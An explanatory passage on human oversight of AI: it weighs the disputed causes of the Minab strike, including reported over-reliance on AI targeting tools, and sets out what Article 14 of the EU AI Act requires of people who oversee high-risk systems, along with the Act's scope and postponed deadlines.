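The causes of the Minab strike are disputed. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision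 and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A human could have made the final decision under any of the officials' explanations, but each calls for a different remedy. If the records wrongly described the school as a military site, a reviewer who relied on them would have had no reason to refuse, even with a whole day to decide. The reviewer would have needed a recent image or someone who knew the building. If people ignored warnings, someone already had the necessary information and others failed to act on it. More time for each target would help most if reviewers could have found the mistake but trusted the system instead of checking.

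### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
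- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

These requirements cover both the power to refuse and the understanding needed to use it. They demand more than a click on "approve", but they don't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Knowing about automation bias may also do little by itself to prevent it. Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could be wrong, yet followed most of its wrong instructions.

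Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who only sees that a colleague has approved a match has little reason to look again.

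The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to a system used only to choose military targets. The article also wouldn't normally cover an agent that cuts a company's cloud bill. For uses such as hiring and credit, the requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and to postpone the requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028.
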